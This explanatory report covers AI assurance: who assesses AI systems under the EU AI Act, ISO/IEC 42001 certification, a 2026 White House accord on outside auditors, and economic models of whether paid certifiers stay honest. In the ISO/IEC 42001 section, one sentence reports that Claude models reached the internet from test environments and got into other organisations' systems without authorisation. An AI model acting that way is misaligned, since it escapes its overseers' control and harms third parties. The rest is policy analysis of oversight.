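# Third-party certification and self-regulation in AI assurance: does an outside assessor add anything?

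## How AI systems are checked by their makers and by outsiders

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence, for people outside a company, that the company's AI system or its practices meet stated requirements. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into three steps: measuring how the system behaves, evaluating the measurements against a benchmark, and communicating the result to those who need it. A company can do all three itself, which is one form of self-regulation, or an outside body can do them. More than 524 companies worked in the British AI assurance market in 2024, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of that market.

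Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applicants from their CVs, and recruiters interview those with high scores. The vendor claims in its brochure that the software treats men and women alike and that engineers tested it for bias before release. An employer thinking of buying the software, or an insurer thinking of covering that employer against lawsuits, would want to know whether both claims are true.

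### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish jointly, defines the standard terms. The vendor does first-party assessment when it tests its own ranking software. An employer does second-party assessment when it runs last year's applicants through the software before buying it, because it has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who act for consumers as second parties. A third-party assessor is a person or body that is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the software.

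ISO/IEC count an assessment as first-party if the assessor acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control, even if the assessor is an outside consultant. Taking the vendor's money does not by itself disqualify an assessor from being a third party. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and use a separate term, impartiality, for freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, describes third parties as having no interest in the deal between seller and buyer, but adds that "they do have a financial interest in the conformity assessment".

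A certifier can depend on vendors' fees and still qualify as a third party. But the rules also require impartiality. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) wrote in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, NIST's primer on the subject, that a certifier's decision has to be free of commercial and financial pressure. People disagree about whether this is possible when the client pays the certifier.

### Audits, declarations and certificates

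An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria set beforehand. A bias audit of the ranking software would examine its inputs and outputs to see whether it treats some group unfairly. A compliance audit would check the vendor's conduct against its own policies and the law. The auditors may be employees or outsiders; the definition of "AI audit" in the Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* covers both. An audit produces findings but need not lead to any further step.

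A further step is a formal statement that the software meets the requirements, which ISO/IEC call attestation. The statement is a declaration if the vendor signs it and a certificate if a third party does. According to Merkel, declarations are far more common than certificates for products worldwide. The EU's AI Act allows both self-assessment and outside assessment. Carnahan and Phelps considered declarations suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where somebody can pull the product from the market. Software that ranks applicants fits these conditions poorly, because an applicant it wrongly scores low will probably never learn of the error, and penalties only work if somebody notices.

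Certificates also differ in whether they cover a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation. If the vendor holds a certificate for its AI management system, a certifier has examined the vendor's policies and procedures and how it follows them. The vendor can get this certificate without anyone testing whether the software ranks women fairly.

Accreditation bodies attest that certifiers are competent, impartial and consistent. Such accreditation is still limited for AI. In September 2025 the UK government found several certifications that claim to show competence in AI assurance, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS was then developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

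Outside the standards bodies, people use these words loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for the technical examination of a system and "assurance" for that plus an examination of the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), a review of seven early schemes and proposals, uses "self-certification" for what ISO/IEC would call a declaration. A buyer therefore learns little from the word "certified" on a brochure without knowing who did the certifying.

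### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

The vendor knows far more about its software than the employer does, which economists call information asymmetry. Cihon and colleagues divide the employer's problem into choosing a good vendor and then telling whether the vendor does what it promised. Both are hard with AI because the systems are complex and opaque, and users usually lack the data and expertise to judge them.

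Some properties of an AI system can be detected only over many observations. Cihon and colleagues call these credence attributes, and bias is one. An employer who fills ten posts a year will see a few rejections that might be unfair or might be chance, but a body that pooled results from hundreds of employers could tell the difference. Other properties, called Potemkin attributes after the sham villages of Russian legend, can't be detected from outside, however many results are collected. For example, someone has to read the developer's records to find out whether engineers tested the software before release.

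Certification is meant to give outsiders information from inside the company and to encourage vendors to behave better, by crediting those that meet the standard and exposing those that don't. Without certification or something like it, careful vendors can lose sales. If one vendor pays for thorough bias testing and a rival only claims to have done it, employers who cannot tell them apart will tend to buy the cheaper product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Frontier AI Auditing* about the most capable general-purpose systems, whose developers they want outsiders to audit.

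Both jobs depend on the certificate being accurate. If biased software passes, the employer is misled into thinking it is fair, and the vendor can take credit without changing anything. Cihon and colleagues call this symbol-substance decoupling. An accurate certificate can also fail to serve its purpose, which they call means-ends decoupling. For example, software that passes an honest test for sex bias may still mark down everyone over fifty if the criteria don't cover age. To keep certificates accurate, they draw on management research to recommend repeated assessments, qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and serious consequences for failure.

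The paper rates self-certification low on accuracy because of its conflict of interest and weak enforcement. It accepts that liability after the fact can help, but this offers little reassurance where the first accident could be a catastrophe. It rates third-party certification of AI systems higher, though the text gives the rating as "medium" and the summary table as "high". These ratings are judgements based on public documents and three interviews. Several of the schemes were still plans, and Malta's had opened but received no applications. The paper makes a good case for outside certification in principle, but offers little evidence on how paid certifiers of AI behave.

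### Rules that companies make for themselves

Self-regulation covers rules that companies set, check or enforce for themselves, alone or through an industry body. The simplest form is a company's own policy. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, for instance, names levels of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Google sets these levels itself and can change them. It revised the framework in September 2025, two months before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, which may have reached the cybersecurity threshold in the earlier version, according to *Digital fairness AI self regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework*, an article by the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia.

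An industry code commits several companies to common rules, sometimes with a body to enforce them. In *Reflections from the 2025 Soft Law Summit*, Smith describes this "soft law" as a source of trust between fast-moving industries and slower governments. Smith directs a US centre for industry self-regulation, so a favourable view is to be expected. CeRAI, a responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists more modest benefits, such as predictable rules for business, evidence that later regulators can use, and less work for government agencies. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds a reason specific to the United States, where more of the work of governing AI falls to industry bodies because Congress is slow and the courts have narrowed what agencies can do.

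Companies can also make legally non-binding promises to a government. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

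Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies in the accord have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Because the companies hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement falls somewhere between self-regulation and an independent check.

Many other arrangements fall in that middle ground. When Cihon and colleagues wrote their paper, Danish business associations and a consumer council were developing a label for IT security and responsible data use. Cihon and colleagues warned of moral hazard in the design, because a single organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the limited audits. ISO/IEC's definitions also allow a trade association to own a certification scheme. An association of hiring-software vendors could therefore write its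 own industry's test, approve the certifiers and take a fee for every certificate, even if each certifier were fully independent of the vendor it assessed.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that a vendor judging its own software has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues write that the AI company deciding whether a system is safe enough also wants it out on time, that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early, and that a close-knit group can talk itself out of its doubts. The paper proposes that we stop relying on companies "checking their own homework". An independent outsider should have no stake in the launch date, and one who has worked with several companies can compare them. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.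 *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, similarly argues that without external audits or sanctions, companies put speed to market ahead of reducing risk.

The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' own evaluations were more mature than outside ones and benefited from better access to the relevant material. It also reported an industry concern that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish what they found. It still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because a company may excuse problems in its own work that an outsider would not.

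Critics of paid certification argue that it passes the vendor's conflict of interest on to the certifier. A hiring-software vendor, for example, chooses and pays its own certifier. A certifier that refuses to certify clients can expect to lose some of them, and a vendor that fears failing can shop for a more lenient one. Employers who would have doubted the vendor's own claims may not think to doubt the certifier's seal. To address this risk, Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms against shopping for auditors, new ways of paying auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" to discipline them.

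Suppose 100 vendors each sell one ranking product, and 20 of the products are biased. If a strict certifier passes all 80 sound products and 5 of the biased ones, an employer who buys a certified product has a 5 in 85 chance of getting a biased one, or about 6%, instead of 20%. If a certifier anxious to keep its clients passes 15 of the biased products along with the 80 sound ones, the chance is 15 in 95, or about 16%. This second certifier slightly helps an employer who would otherwise have chosen at random, but harms one who relies on the seal and skips a trial that would have reduced the risk further.

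Settling the disagreement therefore requires measuring how much the assessor's fee raises the rate of false passes and how much less careful buyers become when they see a seal.

### Five questions for any assurance claim

A reader can put the same questions to a brochure, an audit report or a certificate.

1. Who wrote the criteria? If the vendor picked the test, passing it may mean little. The UK government's guide is blunt about the need for agreed standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". They take time. After interviews with experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices, a UK government unit reported in CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature.

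2. Who appointed the assessor? If an employer, an insurer or a regulator makes the choice, the vendor cannot shop around.

3. Who pays? The answer need not match the answer about appointment. A regulator can pick the assessor and send the vendor the bill.

4. What could the assessor see? Some assessors get a folder of documents. Others get the training data, the model itself and the records of how the vendor monitors and changes it. Assurance firms often struggle to obtain what they need, the UK government found, partly because clients fear for their commercial secrets.

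5. Who checks the assessor? An accreditation body may vouch for the certifier, or somebody may repeat part of the work to see whether the report was true, which is a back-check. Accreditation bodies need checking too. According to Carnahan and Phelps, they issue a first-party statement that they meet the standard for accreditors, and systems of peer assessment exist in which similar bodies evaluate one another.

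## Finding out who must assess an AI system under present rules

A buyer who wants to know who assessed an AI product can start by checking who was required to assess it. In the European Union, Article 43 of the AI Act specifies this, and for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the vendor must assess its own product.

The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, either because of their use or because of the product they are part of. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product already needs an outside assessment. Vendors can sell other AI systems without a conformity assessment, the EU's term for checking a product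 against the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

Even the classification is first judged by the vendor, which assesses whether its own system is high-risk. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The vendor of the CV-ranking software could not use this exemption because its product profiles people, and profiling in a listed area always counts as high-risk.

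### Where the vendor assesses itself

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, vendors must use a procedure based on internal control. According to *Article 43*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an outside assessor designated by an EU state. Employment is one of the seven areas, so the vendor of the ranking software assesses its own product. Seven out of eight doesn't measure the share of products covered, but a great many high-risk systems are likely to fall within these areas, which also include schools, credit and welfare benefits.

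Annex VI sets out the steps, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The vendor first verifies that its quality management system (its written rules for designing, testing and monitoring the software) complies with the Act. It then reviews its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it verifies that it developed the software, and monitors it after sale, as the documentation describes. If satisfied, it signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, so the mark an employer sees on hiring software is the vendor's own (first-party) statement that the software complies.

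The vendor does this once. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of a notified body's follow-up surveillance. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they may be inclined to see the value of outside assessment. Still, the gap matters here because ranking software that learns from recruiters' choices may become more biased over the years, and no outsider is scheduled to check it. A substantial modification does trigger a new assessment, but the vendor carries that out too. Changes that a learning system makes to itself don't count as substantial modifications if the vendor described them in advance.

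The European Commission can move assessment in any of the seven areas to notified bodies. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Until it makes that change, an employer who wants an outside assessment of hiring software must negotiate for one, except where a local rule such as New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit.

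### Where a notified body may have to step in

Biometrics is the eighth area. Suppose a company sells software that infers from callers' voices which customers on a bank's helpline are angry. The Act lists this kind of emotion recognition under biometrics, and the company's assessment route depends on technical standards.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows one counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. If the voice-software company has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitutes called common specifications, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If neither exists, or if the company has followed a standard only in part, it must go to a notified body.

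The notified body follows the procedure in Annex VII, which covers very few of the listed uses. It examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation, can test the software, and returns later to check whether the company still does what it promised. Jacobs and colleagues judge that this procedure largely suits AI, because a single inspection can't show how a system will behave once it changes or meets unforeseen conditions.

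The company may pick any notified body designated for its type of system, and it pays the fee. If the customer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also put the EU's AI Office in charge of some of the third-party assessments that Article 43 requires. The rule applies if one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the task immediately if it does the work inadequately. The vendor still pays the notified body directly but does not choose it. Few systems will qualify, because few need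 a third-party assessment at all.

### Where product law decides

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a manufacturer that builds AI into a regulated product must follow the assessment procedure in that product's own law. For example, EU medical-device law puts software that flags possible strokes on brain scans in a class that needs a notified body, because a missed stroke can kill. The software is therefore high-risk under the AI Act, and the notified body checks the AI requirements during the medical-device assessment rather than in a separate procedure.

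The drawback is that the AI Act relies on decisions that other legislators made with other products in mind. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no third-party assessment even when their risk class is high. If a firm made a version of the stroke software to a doctor's order for one patient, no notified body would have to assess it. And because the AI Act counts a product as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, its requirements for high-risk systems would not apply either. They call this a failure in the legislative design. The 2026 amendments did not change the rule.

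They did fix a different fault in the original Article 43(3), which required a manufacturer to add checks on the AI system's technical documentation to the product-law procedure, but required an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management system only if the product law already did. The Commission's draft amendment would have added the quality management assessment and dropped the documentation checks. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite weakness, since for some products an assessor could then pass the organisation without examining the AI system. The final EU text keeps the documentation checks and adds both the quality management assessment and the follow-up surveillance from Annex VII.

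The revised paragraph also provides that having a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose a third-party procedure. Some product laws let manufacturers skip third-party assessment if they follow harmonised standards. A toy maker, for example, may be able to use that option, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

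The amendments took machinery out of this system entirely by moving it to another part of Annex I. The Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery law itself, to apply by 2 August 2028. Jacobs and colleagues note that machinery law already requires third-party assessment for one group of machines, those in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function.

### When the duties start, and who is available

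None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The European Union postponed the requirements for the uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Products already on the market on those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that starts selling its ranking software in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes might therefore never have to assess it, even internally. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. To find out whether a product must be assessed, a buyer needs to know when it went on sale as well as what it does.

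The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. At the end of 2025, the EU had not cited any harmonised standard for the high-risk requirements in its Official Journal, the step that gives a standard legal effect. The amendments require the Commission to request the necessary standards "without undue delay". Biometric vendors may use internal control only where standards or common specifications exist, so if gaps remain when the duties begin, they will have to use notified bodies.

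Notified bodies need a designation for AI work, and the Commission lists those that have one in NANDO, its public database. The European Union has made designation easier to get. In some sectors, a body that already assesses products such as medical devices can make a single application under both the sector's law and the AI Act. It may also assess the AI in those products before it has an AI designation, if the authorities have checked it against the AI Act's rules on independence and competence, but it must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. A new Annex XIV divides AI into types, from expert systems to generative and agentic AI, and a designation covers only the types it names. A buyer can therefore look up whether the body behind a certificate had the authority to assess that kind of system.

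An insurer should not rely too heavily on the CE mark, even after 2027. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the mark does not protect a manufacturer from product liability, and that a completed assessment often doesn't show that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The compulsory assessments are a year or more away, so a buyer is most likely to see a voluntary certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, published in December 2023. The certifier first reads the company's documents, then visits the company or interviews staff to see whether they follow those documents. It normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment after three.

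The certificate states that the management system conforms to the standard within a given scope, which the company proposes. A vendor with four products can include only one of them, so the scope is worth checking. The company also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls and gives reasons for leaving any out. Buyers can ask for this statement.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the ranking vendor to have a process for identifying the risk that its software treats women unfairly and for deciding what to do about it. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or any other threshold that the software must meet, so a vendor could follow its process, accept a risk that an employer would find intolerable, and keep its certificate.

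Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a US assessment firm. In 2026, as Mascellino recounts, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The certificate may still have been accurate, because it covered how the company manages AI, and good management does not rule out unexpected behaviour by its models.

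Certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to consult on the systems they certify. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditation to that standard alone does not show that a certifier can assess technical systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors must know about AI and its risks, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. These requirements should improve the examination of the management system.

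An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't replace an assessment under the AI Act. A product is legally presumed to comply only if it meets harmonised standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

### Outside evaluation of frontier models in the EU

Article 43 covers AI systems for particular uses. A different part of the Act covers the general-purpose models they are built on. Most large developers of these models have chosen to show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but Meta declined. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

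Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside testing only if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

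The exception for a failed search is reasonable because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and a shortage of evaluators could otherwise hold up a release indefinitely. But the developer, which wants to launch, writes the call for evaluators and judges the applicants. The check on the developer is a report to the AI Office, in which it must justify using no outside evaluator, or explain its choice if it used one. The strictness of the exception depends on how closely the AI Office reads those reports.

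### The White House accord

In the United States, the September 2026 accord between President Trump and six AI companies comes closest to a general expectation of outside audits. Mascellino describes the accord as having four layers. Each company sets up internal controls over its models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then independently assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

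Under the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company appoints its own assessor, since it is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish it or send it to the government.

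The accord itself had no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors, form the internal teams and announce a process for putting controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. So each company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will work with. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

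It is also unclear who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this sort of gap a giant loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation rule. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Either way, the companies under audit would strongly influence the criteria.

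A signatory can do more than the accord calls for. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its own employees. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is paying Accenture, though Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that it has said pooled or government funding would be better. Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the approach will create meaningful oversight. Publication at least lets outsiders judge METR's reasoning, which they could not do if the report went only to the board. But Anthropic chose these measures itself,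 and the other five companies do not have to adopt them.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, according to Mascellino. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### American laws and bills

The two main state laws on frontier AI, as signed in 2025, do not require outside audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This puts some pressure on developers to use outside evaluators, since one that used none would have to say so. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

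Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month in the newsletter Transformer, compared three proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backs according to Rubio-Licht, contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. These outside assessors would answer to the government, and companies could not replace them with more agreeable ones.

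The table compares the present arrangements on the five questions from the previous section. The EU rows describe the position once the postponed duties apply.

| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria? | Who appoints the assessor? | Who pays? | What can the assessor see? | Who checks the assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control (hiring software) | EU legislators and standards bodies | Nobody; the vendor assesses itself | Vendor | Everything the vendor has | Public authorities, usually after sale |
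| EU notified body (some biometrics) | EU legislators and standards bodies | Vendor; a public authority steps in for police, migration and EU institutions; the Commission in AI Office cases | Vendor, as a rule | Management system, technical documentation, tests of the system | The national authority that designated it |
| EU product law (medical software) | The same, plus the product's own law | Manufacturer, where a third party is necessary | Manufacturer | Management system, technical documentation, tests of the system | The national authority that designated it |
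| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | ISO/IEC; the company proposes the scope | Company | Company | Policies, records and staff within the scope | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code in outline; developer and evaluator in detail | Developer, unless an exception applies | Usually the developer | The model, with access the developer arranges | The AI Office, through the developer's report |
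| White House accord | The companies | Company | Company | Left open | Left open |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer, within the law's headings | No outside assessor required | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

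## Working out what a paid assessor gains by being honest

Most of the outside assessors described so far are paid by the companies they assess, and those companies can usually replace them. We can partly calculate whether an assessor in that position has good reason to report honestly.

If a certifier finds that the vendor's ranking software is biased against women, it can refuse the certificate and lose the client, or give the software a false pass and keep the client. Honesty pays financially if the chance that somebody discovers the false pass, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the profit lost by refusing (the "honesty condition").

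Suppose the vendor pays $400,000 a year, a quarter of that is profit, and the certifier expects five more years of work. Refusing the certificate then costs the certifier $500,000 in profit. If a false pass has a 1 in 20 chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $10 million for honesty to be more profitable, because 5% of $10 million is $500,000. If the chance is one in five, the penalty only has to exceed $2.5 million. These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples here, so readers with better ones can substitute them.

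The penalty needed to keep the certifier honest depends on how much business it would lose by refusing to certify the product. If there is a 40% chance that the vendor leaves after a refusal, the certifier expects to lose $200,000, and the penalty needed at a 5% chance of detection falls to $4 million. If the certifier's firm also makes $150,000 a year in profit from selling the vendor consulting, five years of certification and consulting are worth $1.25 million, and the penalty needed rises to $25 million. A certifier that intends to pass the product regardless can also save money by skipping the tests.

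The penalty can be a fine, damages, the loss of accreditation or the loss of other clients. But a certifier can't lose more than it has. If the firm is worth $3 million, a $10 million fine deters it no more than a $3 million one. A regulator dealing with small assessors will therefore often do better by raising the chance of discovery than the fine.

### What a pass tells a buyer

Suppose 70 of 100 systems comply with a requirement. If every vendor declares its own system compliant, 70% of the declarations are true, which a buyer who knew the market could have guessed without reading them. If an assessor passes all 70 compliant systems and wrongly passes 80% of the other 30, it gives 94 passes, of which about 74% are true. If it wrongly passes only 20% of the other 30, it gives 76 passes, of which about 92% are true.

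The lenient assessor adds very little to the vendors' own claims, even though every vendor has paid a fee. As the table shows, how much the strict assessor adds depends on how many systems already complied.

| Systems that comply | Every vendor declares compliance | Assessor passes 80% of the rest | Assessor passes 20% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 30% of passes true | 35% | 68% |
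| 70 of 100 | 70% | 74% | 92% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 96% | 99% |

Even a strict assessor adds little in a market where nearly everyone complies, unless the few failures are very harmful. It adds a great deal where most systems fall short, but a third of its passes there are still wrong. It also has to refuse 56 out of 100 vendors, and the pressure to keep clients is greatest when it must refuse so many.

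### An honest certifier may still reveal little

Economists were studying certifiers' incentives well before AI certification existed. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that finds out the quality of sellers' products and then chooses what to tell buyers. In the settings it covers, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether a product is above some minimal standard.

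For example, suppose a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, only the seller knows that value, and inspection costs the certifier nothing. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, every seller will pay for a certificate, even one that reveals nothing. Certified products then sell for the average value, $50, and the certifier can charge nearly all of it. If the certificate gives the exact value instead, sellers of poor products stop buying it. The certifier then does best by charging $25, which only the better half of sellers pay, and earns an average of $12.50 per seller.

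Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Without such competition, real certifiers often behave much as the model predicts. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost.

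Buyers lose more from certificates that reveal little when sellers can improve their products. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certificate revealing almost nothing gives producers no reason to bribe the certifier, but that without some disclosure they have no reason to invest in quality. A vendor whose software barely passes a bias test gets the same seal as one whose software did far better. An employer should therefore ask the vendor for the test results as well as the certificate.

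### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier never lies. The usual reply to the worry that a paid certifier might lie is that it sells trust and would be foolish to ruin its reputation for one client. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out when that reply holds.

In Strausz's basic model, a new seller arrives each period with one product. The certifier can inspect the product honestly for a fee or sell the seller a false top grade for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality by using the product, and they never trust the certifier again after one false grade.

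If the certifier charges a $25 fee and the same products are worth up to $100, uncertified products sell for $25 on average. A false top grade would raise the price of a poor product to $100, so its seller would pay a bribe of up to $75. An honest certifier earns an average of $12.50 a period, so it stays honest only if its future profits are worth at least $75 to it today, or six periods' earnings. A certifier that is impatient or expects to leave the business soon will take the bribe.

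Several of Strausz's results follow from this comparison. A certifier can more easily stay honest when it expects a lot of future work. If two certifiers split the market evenly at the same fee, each earns $6.25 a period and needs future profits worth twelve periods' earnings to resist the same bribe. Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave one certifier with the whole market. High fees also help, and may have to exceed what a monopolist would otherwise charge. The effect is small in this example, where a fee of $29 reduces the requirement from six periods' earnings to about 5.8.

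This creates a trade-off for a regulator, since competition may encourage certifiers to disclose more, as Lizzeri found, but also give each of them less to lose by lying.

The basic model leaves out the pressure that worries most critics, because each seller comes only once and cannot threaten to take next year's business elsewhere. This omission matters for Strausz's criticism of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law that restricted auditors' consulting work after the energy company Enron collapsed. Strausz argued that the Act could make auditors less honest by reducing the future profits they would lose if caught. That argument holds for profits from other clients. But consulting profits from the audited company disappear if the auditor annoys it, so in the honesty condition they add to the gain from dishonesty.

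### Inflated ratings and shopping for them

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an assessor that depends on its client's approval. A credit rating agency receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. It shows its proposed rating to the issuer, the firm selling the investment, which pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns nothing from a bad rating. Some investors take ratings at face value, and others understand the agency's conflict of interest. If an investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

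The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation. This is the honesty condition, with the fee as the profit at stake. Inflation is more likely when more investors trust the ratings, because they will buy more of an overrated investment and the issuer will pay more for the rating. It is also more likely for large or repeat clients, and in a boom, when fewer investments fail and expose the agency. When a single agency inflates its ratings, the market as a whole does worse than it would with no agency.

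Bolton and colleagues suggest several reasons why investors might be so trusting. One is that regulation allows fund managers to buy only highly rated investments, and a manager who needs the rating has less reason to ask whether it is accurate. If a regulator made AI certificates compulsory, some employers would probably behave the same way and look for the cheapest one that satisfies the law.

A second agency does not solve the problem in this model. Investors would learn more from two honest ratings than from one, but the issuer can collect both and publish only the better one. For many values of the model's inputs, the market works less well with two agencies than with one.

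Shopping for ratings can mislead buyers even if every assessor is honest. In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp studied a market in which each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value and the issuer chooses which forecasts to publish. They wanted to explain why ratings had become inflated only recently, although issuers had paid for them since the 1970s. Their explanation was that assets had become more complex. When an asset is simple, the agencies' forecasts are much the same, so the issuer gains nothing by getting several. When it is complex, the forecasts differ, and the issuer can publish the highest, which is likely to be too high.

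Suppose an honest assessor's test wrongly passes a biased product 5% of the time. A vendor that quietly commissions three such tests, with independent errors, has a 14% chance of at least one pass. If the product is harder to judge and each test wrongly passes it 30% of the time, the chance is 66%. The employer sees a genuine certificate from an honest assessor and cannot know about the other two tests.

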